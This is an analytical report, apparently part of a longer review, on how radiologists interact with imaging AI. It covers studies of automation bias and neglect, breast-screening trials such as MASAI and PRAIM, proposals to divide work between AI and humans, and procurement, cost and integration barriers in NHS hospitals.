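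Rejection rates varied widely among individual radiologists. The median rate fell from about 20% to zero. Among those who disagreed most (the 95th percentile), the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth.

Some of this variation is probably chance. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, and the tool would have flagged about 32 of those at its usual rate. A radiologist who received two flags and rejected one would have a rejection rate of 50%.

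### What hovering over an alert can show

The software recorded when a radiologist moved the pointer over the preview image in an alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often each one did this.

| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with the tool's positive results |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who hovered over 26% of alerts agreed with the tool most. The researchers suggest that the two groups at 81% disagreed with the tool for different reasons. Those who seldom hovered may have skipped the alerts and relied on their own reading of the scans, while those who hovered most may have examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it.

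This resembles the difference between unengaged and engaged use at Urbanside, but hovering is a crude measure of engagement. A radiologist can ignore the preview and study the same artery on the full scan, or hover over the preview without thinking about it. The software also recorded every hover as lasting one minute, so a glance and a close look appear the same in the data. Each group had only 38 or 39 radiologists, and a radiologist with a handful of alerts counted as much as one with a thousand. The pattern is worth testing, but it doesn't justify telling radiologists to hover over a quarter of alerts.

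### Speed, workload and deaths

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that the tool improved workflow without harming patients, but their figures give little support for the claim about workflow. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, when moving it up the queue could no longer save time. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For patients with a clot, it rose by about 23 minutes. Schmuelling and colleagues also found that reporting was no faster, but neither result rules out a benefit in a hospital with longer queues.

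The main evidence for better workflow is that the average radiologist signed 10.4 of these scans a month after the tool arrived, up from 5.3 before. But demand for the scans had been rising for years, and fewer radiologists were signing them (187, down from 309). Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's work, so the increase is weak evidence of higher overall productivity.

The total number of scans rose by 16%, but this compares more than seven years before the tool with between two and five years after it, depending on the site. The number of scans per year therefore grew much faster.

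Deaths are even harder to interpret. The share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, which is too large a change to be chance. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, which fits the one-year figures (11.71% and 11.84%) better. The tool may not have caused the 30-day rise, because emergency departments ordered 56% of the scans before the tool was introduced and 75% afterwards, and the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic.

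The tool could also have saved lives without visibly changing these figures, because only about 12% of the patients had a clot. If it had prevented one death for every 100 patients with clots, overall mortality would have fallen by 0.12 percentage points.

A hospital in Tel Aviv reported the opposite trend with a brain-bleed tool. *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives* (Ridley, 2021) describes lower mortality among patients with bleeds in the year after adoption than in the year before. That comparison has the same weakness, because patients, staff and treatments can change from one year to the next.

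The eight US sites offer a better test because they started using the tool at different times. Three started in August and September 2019, and another did not start until July 2022. For almost three years, researchers can compare changes at sites with and without the tool, all of which were affected by the pandemic. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use these comparisons to estimate how the tool itself affected diagnoses, treatment and deaths.

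## Do radiologists diagnose better when they weigh AI findings themselves?

Radiologists do not reliably diagnose better when they see an AI's findings, even when the AI is more accurate than most of them. In the largest experiment, AI predictions improved diagnoses on some chest X-rays and worsened them on others, and average accuracy barely changed. Breast-screening programmes have found more cancers with AI, but their software also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, or showed an alert only after the radiologist had made an assessment. Part of the gain may therefore come from how the programmes divided the work.

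### How an ideal reader would combine two opinions

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a faint shadow on an X-ray is disease, and then learns that the AI has flagged the X-ray. The AI flags 60% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of six, meaning it is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it.

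The ideal reader converts the 20% to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts back:

odds before = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

odds after = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5

chance of disease = 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%

Real readers may move only part of the way. Economists describe this with a weight *b* on the AI's evidence and a weight *d* on the reader's own:

log(odds after) = *d* × log(odds before) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio)

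Both weights are 1 for the ideal reader. If *d* is 1 but *b* is 0.5, the odds become 0.25 × √6, or 0.61, and the chance of disease is about 38%. A reader shows automation neglect if *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias if *b* is larger.

Radiologists seldom know the likelihood ratio of a result. Many tools give a score instead, and a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, as the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

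### Why two readings of one image are not independent

Multiplying by six is correct only if the AI's result is independent of the radiologist's impression, both among patients who are ill and among those who are not. That is unlikely when both are based on the same X-ray, because the shadow that made the radiologist suspicious probably raised the AI's score too.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with a shadow like this one, 20 have the disease. The AI flags 15 of the 20 sick patients and 40 of the 80 healthy ones, because the shadow often triggers a flag whether or not the patient is ill. Of the 55 flagged patients, 15 are ill, so the correct estimate is 27%. The reader who multiplied the odds by six and got 60% counted the shadow as evidence twice. The reader who half-trusted the AI and got 38% also overestimated the risk.

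Double counting can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist thinks one patient is 60% likely to have it. The AI gives that patient a 30% chance. If the AI usually gives 70% to X-rays that look this suspicious, 30% is reassuringly low, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who compares the 30% only with the 10% base rate would treat it as evidence for the disease and raise the estimate to about 85%.

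### The experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how radiologists combine their own judgment with an AI's. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists rated the probability of each finding on a slider and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They had either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

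The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness:

1. In the first, 159 radiologists read a different set of patients in each condition, so they never saw a patient twice.
2. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases.
3. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

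The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. Panels tend to agree poorly on airspace opacity, one of the two main findings, but the results held when the researchers kept only the cases where the panel's answer was clear.

The AI, a Stanford research model called CheXpert, had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own moved about 18% closer to them, but on average came no closer to the panel's answers. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' predictions 4% closer to the panel's answers.

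The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. They also got worse on cases where, without AI, they had been confident that nothing was there.

More information would never make an ideal reader worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake radiologists were making. The best-fitting model had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, which means that radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. They also treated the two sets of evidence as independent. With these weights, the radiologist in the example above would go from 20% to about 32%, far below 60% but still above the correct 27%.

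Automation neglect on its own would have been fairly harmless. A reader who moves too little, but in the right direction, still gains something from the AI. Double counting does the damage, as the researchers' division of the readings suggests:

| How the radiologist should respond to the AI | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel's answer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move in the expected direction, at least as far as if the opinions were independent | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
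| Move in the expected direction, but less far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Move in the opposite direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

The three changes add up to almost zero when weighted by their shares. The shares depend on the researchers' statistical estimate of the correct response, so they are less certain than the overall result. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

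These results may not apply to AI that marks findings on the image. In this experiment, the AI gave radiologists a probability for each finding but didn't mark the X-ray. Like Urbanside's pediatric radiologists, they had no particular place to recheck when the AI disagreed with them. When AI circles a spot on a lung CT, a radiologist can settle the disagreement by looking there, without calculating how much weight to give the AI. The participants also got no feedback on their mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether feedback would have helped them learn to use the AI better.

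### Who gains from the AI?

Radiologists in the same data responded very differently to AI assistance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the participants across 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, the average error ranged from about 6 points for the best radiologist to 14 for the worst. With AI, changes in individual radiologists' error ranged from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 1.3.

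Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would improve with AI. Those who made more errors alone did not consistently improve more either. Someone who reads a case unusually badly by chance will probably read the next one better, with or without AI, so comparing the two readings makes AI look helpful to poor readers. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they skipped this step, they found a strong but false relationship between errors made alone and improvement with AI.

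*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a newer analysis of all 227 radiologists, compared how often each radiologist was right with how confident they were. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from AI, probably because they knew when they were likely to be wrong and should listen to a second opinion. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate gained more.

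The differences are small, though. Accuracy across the 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and a typical difference in calibration was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point. In a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match the earlier study, neither relationship was statistically significant. A hospital could not use these results to decide which of its radiologists should have AI.

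### When the experimenters make the AI wrong

In experiments on automation bias, researchers usually show radiologists advice that is known to be wrong instead, and see how many follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

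| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures to clinical practice because the AI was simulated.

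Another problem with reading these results as a measure of bias is that any reader who gives an AI some weight will do worse on cases chosen because the AI is wrong. The ideal reader who went from 20% to 60% responded correctly to the evidence, even if the patient turns out to be healthy and the AI misled them. After ten correct suggestions in a row, Dratsch's participants had good reason to take the eleventh seriously. To show that they relied on the AI too much, a study would have to weigh what they lost when it was wrong against what they gained when it was right.

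The same objection applies to studies that count answers matching the AI's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with radiology residents, counted any answer that matched a wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone. In a study from Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

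In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks were false alarms on harmless variations, such as a small funnel-shaped widening where one artery branches from another. The table shows how often readers gave these scans the lowest rating, "unremarkable".

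| Readers' experience | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers recognised harmless arteries as well as the experts did, but fell behind them when the AI marked those arteries. However, each group apparently had only three readers, so one suggestible person could account for much of the difference. Rating a harmless artery as more suspicious is also a less serious error than making a wrong diagnosis.

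### Cancers the AI leaves unmarked

AI may be more dangerous when it fails to mark a cancer than when it marks healthy tissue. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI from Lunit, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would fail often. It missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked healthy tissue in another 14.

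On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at fewer places per second, 0.44 compared with 0.47. This change was small compared with the loss of sensitivity, so a less thorough search probably explains only part of that loss. Some readers may have looked at the cancer but judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

The readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. In one case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read alone. With AI, only two did, even though the software had put three marks on the image. The marks scored no higher than 35 out of 100, and such low scores may have reassured the readers.

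If the readers simply recalled fewer women in the second round, that would also explain why they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't rule this out, though a fall of 32 points is large for a general change in caution. The published summaries don't report how the readers did on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, which would be the most helpful result here.

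Whether the AI does harm overall also depends on that result. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers in practice. A 32-point drop in readers' sensitivity on those cancers would lower their sensitivity across all cancers by about 3 points. The AI would make up for this if it raised their sensitivity by about 4 points on the other 90%.

Studies with a more ordinary mix of cases suggest that radiologists can diagnose better with AI. In an eye-tracking experiment at Radboud University Medical Center, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer (Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*). RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that they detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their attention on suspicious areas. Pesapane mentions another study, published a week after the one by Taib and colleagues,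 in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

However, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer*, a meta-analysis of studies on three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement when junior or senior radiologists used AI.

### What the AI did in real screening

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, so planners can do more with AI than show its findings to a reader. The largest randomized trial is MASAI in Sweden, whose final results appeared in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The largest study of any kind is PRAIM in Germany (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI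 for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Eisemann and colleagues also summarise an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD.

| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found, compared with two radiologists without AI | False alarms or recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose single or double reading and supported detection | 29% more | Same specificity, 98.5% |
| PRAIM | Tagged some mammograms as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist passed a highly suspicious one | 17.6% more | 2.5% fewer recalls, not significant |
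| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of the two radiologists | 4% more | 4% fewer recalls |

#### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%.

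AusDoc's headline overstates the trial's result on interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 women in groups of 53,000, which could easily be chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that standard.

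Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (screen-detected and interval) that were found at screening, was significantly higher in the AI group than in the control group, at 80.5% versus 73.8%. Based on the published rates, the AI group had about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 found later, compared with 262 and 93 in the control group. Most of the difference in sensitivity therefore comes from the roughly 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would have become dangerous and others might never have caused harm, but both kinds count as successes in the sensitivity figure.

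The MASAI trial cannot show whether the radiologists weighed the AI's marks well, because the AI group differed from the control group in two ways. The software marked suspicious areas, and it also concentrated second readings on the riskiest mammograms. Separating the two effects would require a third group in which the AI chose the number of readers but displayed no marks.

#### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist's own reading

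PRAIM comes closer to testing the radiologist's judgment. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI, from the company Vara, tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal in the worklist and applied a "safety net" to the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these mammograms without marks. If they judged one unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and they had to reconsider and either accept or reject the alert.

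In the group read with AI support, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every eleven alerts. With the older CAD software discussed earlier, a radiologist could expect to discount thousands of false marks for each additional cancer. Breast radiologists at Urbanside may have learned that checking was rarely worth the effort, but PRAIM's radiologists had reason to learn that it often was. They spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms that triggered the alert, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged as normal.

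This is the best evidence that radiologists can weigh an AI finding well in routine work. They formed their own opinion first, and the alerts were rare, marked a specific location and were fairly often right. A second radiologist also read each mammogram and could have noticed some of the 204 cancers, so the researchers' statement that these would otherwise have been missed may be too strong. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected pointed to cancers.

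The overall gain is less certain than the alert figures. PRAIM was not randomized, and the radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, corrected for this statistically and still found the gain when they used several other methods.

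More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. The detection rate for this condition rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not statistically significant.

PRAIM also measured what radiologists added when the AI tagged a mammogram as normal. They sent 8,032 of these mammograms to a consensus meeting and recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. If nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers and made 15% fewer recalls than standard double reading. Whether that trade-off would be worthwhile depends on how much harm a recall does and on the cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists found.

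#### AI as one of the two readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologist and the AI each gave an opinion, so the radiologist's first reading stayed independent. This led to more disagreement, and cases needing a further decision rose by 38%, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Radiologists had to weigh the AI's finding only in those disputed cases.

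A British evaluation of Google's mammography AI simulated the same change, replacing the second reader with the AI. On 115,973 old mammograms from five NHS services, the AI found 54.1% of the cancers that emerged within 39 months, while the first radiologist found 43.7% (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The replacement would have increased detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%, but the simulation had to assume what radiologists would decide when they disagreed with the AI. When the researchers ran the software live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they found that its threshold needed readjusting.

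In the study of a cancer-enriched cohort, radiologists read second, after either the AI or a colleague. They were better at overturning the AI's wrong opinions than a colleague's, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Yet final accuracy was lower with the AI, 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because its badly chosen threshold produced more false alarms than a human first reader did, and the radiologists did not catch enough of them.

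### The case for separate roles

If radiologists combine their opinions with an AI's so poorly, hospitals could stop asking them to. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the experiment with 227 radiologists, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made this case in an editorial in *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) sets out their three models:

1. In the AI-first model, the AI does the opening part of the work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
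2. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the scan and the AI does what follows, such as writing the report and suggesting follow-up.
3. In the case allocation model, the AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital might switch between models, for example using the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching. Rajpurkar and Topol argue that separating the work should avoid both automation neglect and automation bias, in a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation is the most promising of the three models.

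The experiment directly supports dividing cases between radiologists and AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the harm of a missed finding. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. Even if a missed finding was assumed to be very harmful, the best plan involved a radiologist in only about half of the cases, and in most of those the radiologist worked without AI.

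That calculation dealt with one finding at a time, but a single scan can involve several. An AI may be confident that an X-ray shows no airspace opacity and uncertain about a nodule on the same image. If a radiologist has to open the X-ray to check the nodule, leaving the opacity to the AI saves little time. Allocating whole scans works best in screening, where there is essentially one question, and PRAIM's "normal" tag is an example of how this might work. A chest X-ray that the AI clears may still show something it was never trained to find.

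Under allocation, radiologists who know that the AI has already removed the easy cases will expect more disease in the rest, and may read them differently from the mixed cases in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues leave this question to later research. Trainees would also see fewer healthy scans, and they learn what disease looks like partly by seeing a great many of them.

The other two "role separation" models only partly avoid the problem, because a radiologist who starts from an AI's summary of the records still has to decide whether to believe it, and one who signs an AI-written report still has to check it. *Beyond autonomy* argues that medicine needs AI teammates instead of AI doctors. But part of its evidence is a study in which experts deferred to an AI even though their own first judgment had been correct, which is a reason to separate the roles.

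PRAIM suggests a middle course. Its safety net showed radiologists the AI's finding only after they had settled on their own reading, and only if the two disagreed and the AI's confidence was very high. Rajpurkar and Topol's objection to assistive AI is much weaker against this arrangement than against a list of probabilities beside every X-ray. Pesapane also recommends that trainees form their own reading before they open the AI's output.

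### Checking a report that the AI has drafted

Drafted reports raise the stakes, because the AI's opinion then covers the whole scan and arrives as finished text.

An AI-drafted report is harder to check than an AI mark on an image. A radiologist can check a circle on a lung by looking at one spot, but checking the sentence "no pneumothorax" means following the edge of both lungs, and a typical report contains several such sentences. The draft may also omit a finding. Verifying it therefore means reading the full scan. The draft can still save dictation time, but if it saves much more than that, the radiologist is probably checking less.

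If experienced readers overlook more cancers when the AI displays no mark, as the results on unmarked cancers suggest, they may also overlook findings that a fluent draft omits. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that confident, well-written text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

Senior radiologists have long corrected trainees' drafts, so checking an AI's findings is partly familiar work. But a trainee can say which finding they were unsure about, and the senior radiologist learns over months what each trainee tends to miss, whereas an AI's weak points may change with its next update.

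Most claims made for report-drafting software don't address how well radiologists correct the drafts. Harrison.ai's announcement was about its product's regulatory status. The experts who rated Flamingo-CXR's drafts as acceptable were judging the text, and their ratings are useful but don't show what a busy radiologist would have signed. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that most studies of radiology AI similarly test the algorithm alone and not its interaction with radiologists.

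An independent trial could fill this evidence gap by randomly assigning radiologists to read the same scans with or without an AI draft report. Some drafts would contain an invented finding and others would omit a real one. Researchers would count the errors left in the signed reports and measure the time saved. A third group should state its findings before seeing the draft. If that group caught many more omissions, hospitals would have a strong reason to have radiologists make their own findings first and then compare them with the draft.

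## What besides opacity keeps hospitals from using imaging AI?

Cost, slow approvals and difficult IT work stop many imaging tools before a radiologist sees their output. Together, they are probably a bigger reason than opacity that hospitals don't use these tools. Opacity matters more once a tool is running, because radiologists who cannot see why it marked a spot have to spend time checking and may have to defend their decision in court.

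### How many hospitals use AI?

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many radiologists use AI. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of European Society of Radiology members. Of the 572 people who replied, 48% used AI in clinical practice and another 25% planned to. But the society had emailed about 28,000 members, so only 2% replied, and those already interested in AI were probably the most likely to reply. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) reports a response rate of 2.5% for the society's 2022 survey.

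The UK census described earlier, which found some AI in three-quarters of departments, is more reliable because every department answered it. But a department counts as a user even if it runs only one tool on one kind of scan. Around half of England's NHS trusts (the organisations that run its public hospitals) use AI for chest X-rays, according to Digital Watch's *UK deepens AI adoption in healthcare with new NHS funding*. The government has set aside £20 million to extend this use to every trust by 2029.

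### Choosing a tool and signing the contract

The chest programme began in 2023, when NHS England gave £21 million to 66 trusts, or about £320,000 each. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers ten of the 12 regional networks that bought the tools for the trusts. Between March and September 2024, the researchers held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They followed three networks closely.

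| | Contract signed | Tool in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September–December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July–December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

Across the whole programme, 24 trusts were using their tool by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. A year and a half after the planned start, about a third of the trusts were still not using one, even though they had applied to take part and had outside funding.

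Choosing a supplier caused the first delay. Each network received four to nine bids, and some selection panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent a lot of technical documentation, but little of it was adapted to the hospitals' own computer systems. Panel members thought a demonstration on those systems would have helped.

Good evidence was also scarce. Becker and colleagues cite a review of 100 products on the European market. Only 18 had evidence that went beyond accuracy to effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. In the 2024 survey, 35% of respondents named a lack of validation or scientific evidence as a main barrier.

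Quality generally mattered more than price in the programme's choice of bids. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that quality made up 40–80% of a bid's score and price 20–50%. The winning bids ranked between first and third on quality but as low as seventh on price. A hospital spending its own money might well give price more weight.

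Sixteen suppliers bid and two won contracts. The losing bidders asked for explanations, and some alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign for their trusts, so either one trust had to sign on behalf of the others or each had to negotiate its own contract, which added several more weeks.

### Approvals and the image archive

Next, each trust had to approve the tool's use of patient data and its clinical safety. Many trusts would not or could not process another trust's forms, so staff repeated the same paperwork. Some committees met rarely, and one trust avoided the wait by having its safety officer assess the hazards during a long project meeting.

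The tool also has to exchange data with the hospital's image archive and its worklist and reporting software. Trusts had bought these from different suppliers, so a connection that worked in one hospital often had to be rebuilt for the next. One network had already standardised its systems and could build the connection once. Another used the programme to move its hospitals onto a common archive, which delayed the tool's installation but should make later tools easier to install.

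Farič, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system*, found similar problems in a study run from Edinburgh. In 2022 they interviewed 39 people, including 22 clinicians and imaging staff at UK hospitals, about Veye Lung Nodules, which detects and measures nodules on chest CTs. At one site, a fault between a server and the archive had delayed the launch by about a month. At another, results sometimes arrived too late. A trainee there who reported urgent scans as they came off the scanner said they would not wait for the software and measured nodules without it.

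*Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 12 of the 40 staff in one Swedish hospital's radiology department. One radiologist said the IT department could take a year to give a final answer on whether a tool could be installed. A colleague said setting up a new system to everyone's satisfaction also often took a year. Once the AI was running, it quite often froze, lagged or logged people out.

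Connecting a tool appears to be less of a problem in Becker and colleagues' survey, where only 18% of users reported major difficulties. But 38% skipped the question, perhaps because radiologists often leave this work to others, and the users surveyed would not have included hospitals that had given up on a tool.

### Learning where the tool fails

In the NHS programme, suppliers usually trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. Staff learned to finish their own reading before opening the AI's result. Afterwards, some wanted to practise on real cases, and some still did not feel confident, according to Ramsay and colleagues' 2026 report. Senior clinicians also asked who would be accountable if the AI missed something, a question the training did not address.

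The most useful knowledge seems to come from experience. Users of the nodule software told Farič and colleagues that it could miss even large masses near the blood vessels in the middle of the chest and performed poorly on growths inside the airways, so they searched those areas with particular care. They didn't need to know how the network worked to do this. A supplier could teach new users much of this on the first day if somebody had collected the errors.

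Hospitals in the Edinburgh study did not pool their figures on false alarms or missed nodules, partly because of rules on sharing data, so each had to discover the tool's weaknesses for itself.

### Who pays after the free trial?

Respondents to the 2024 survey chose cost most often as a barrier (49%), ahead of legal issues (44%). Only 9% said their department had a budget for AI, while 62% said it had none and the rest did not know.

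Hospitals normally pay a fee per scan for the nodule software, but those in the Edinburgh study did not pay this fee during the trial. Several were unsure whether they could justify the expense afterwards. One radiologist believed the hospital would have to show an economic benefit within 12 months and doubted that it could. The developer also supplied a dedicated project manager and other help, which Farič and colleagues thought it probably could not offer every later customer.

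A second phase of the NHS evaluation compared costs before and after hospitals introduced AI. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports that overall costs fell and patients' health improved, but by a negligible amount. It describes the cost of introducing a tool as modest for a radiology department, but warns of notable gaps in the figures. Hospitals often took clinicians or IT specialists away from their normal work to manage the project. This strains departments that are already short of staff, even if little of the lost time appears in the accounts.

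The history of computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, suggests that payment can matter a lot. US hospitals adopted CAD quickly in the 2000s, after Medicare raised its payment for it, even though the software gave no reasons for its marks. Other things changed in those years too, including the move from film to digital images, but opacity did not stop hospitals from buying a tool that insurers paid for.

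Hospitals also face expenses after they buy a tool. In the Edinburgh study, a system upgrade at one hospital caused a configuration fault that impaired the tool's performance. Catching such a fault requires the local testing that small hospitals struggle to afford. The NHS evaluators were surprised that many trusts were so poorly equipped to monitor their tools, and that NHS England had apparently not considered this when it chose whom to fund. One trust lost its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

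### Why a time-saving tool can add work

Curtis Langlotz of Stanford told Imaging Technology News that "in some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down" because radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026).

If a radiologist reads 40 chest CTs a day and the software marks three spots on each that the radiologist had not flagged, checking the marks at 20 seconds each takes 40 minutes a day. The software would have to save a minute per scan elsewhere to make up for that time.

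Many radiologists who use AI have not noticed a reduction in their workload. Of the 185 radiologists in Becker and colleagues' survey who used AI for diagnosis, 76% considered its findings generally reliable, but 70% said it had not reduced their workload and 23% said it had. The paper also cites an analysis of published studies in which AI reduced radiologists' workload in 4% of cases and increased it in 48%. In *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine* (Drogt, Milota and colleagues, 2024), radiologists at a university hospital in Utrecht said they still had to verify the findings of a lung-clot tool they considered very accurate, and some found its alerts disruptive.

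AI saved time in the bone-age trial and in Swedish screening, where most mammograms needed one radiologist instead of two, but false flags on healthy head scans slowed teleradiologists. Whether AI saves or adds time generally depends on whether it takes over a step that someone used to do or adds a finding for someone to check.

The nodule software calculated a nodule's volume, which radiologists had previously measured by hand. One radiologist stopped doing the most detailed searches for nodules, confident that the software would find them. That saves time but removes the search that would have caught a nodule the software missed.

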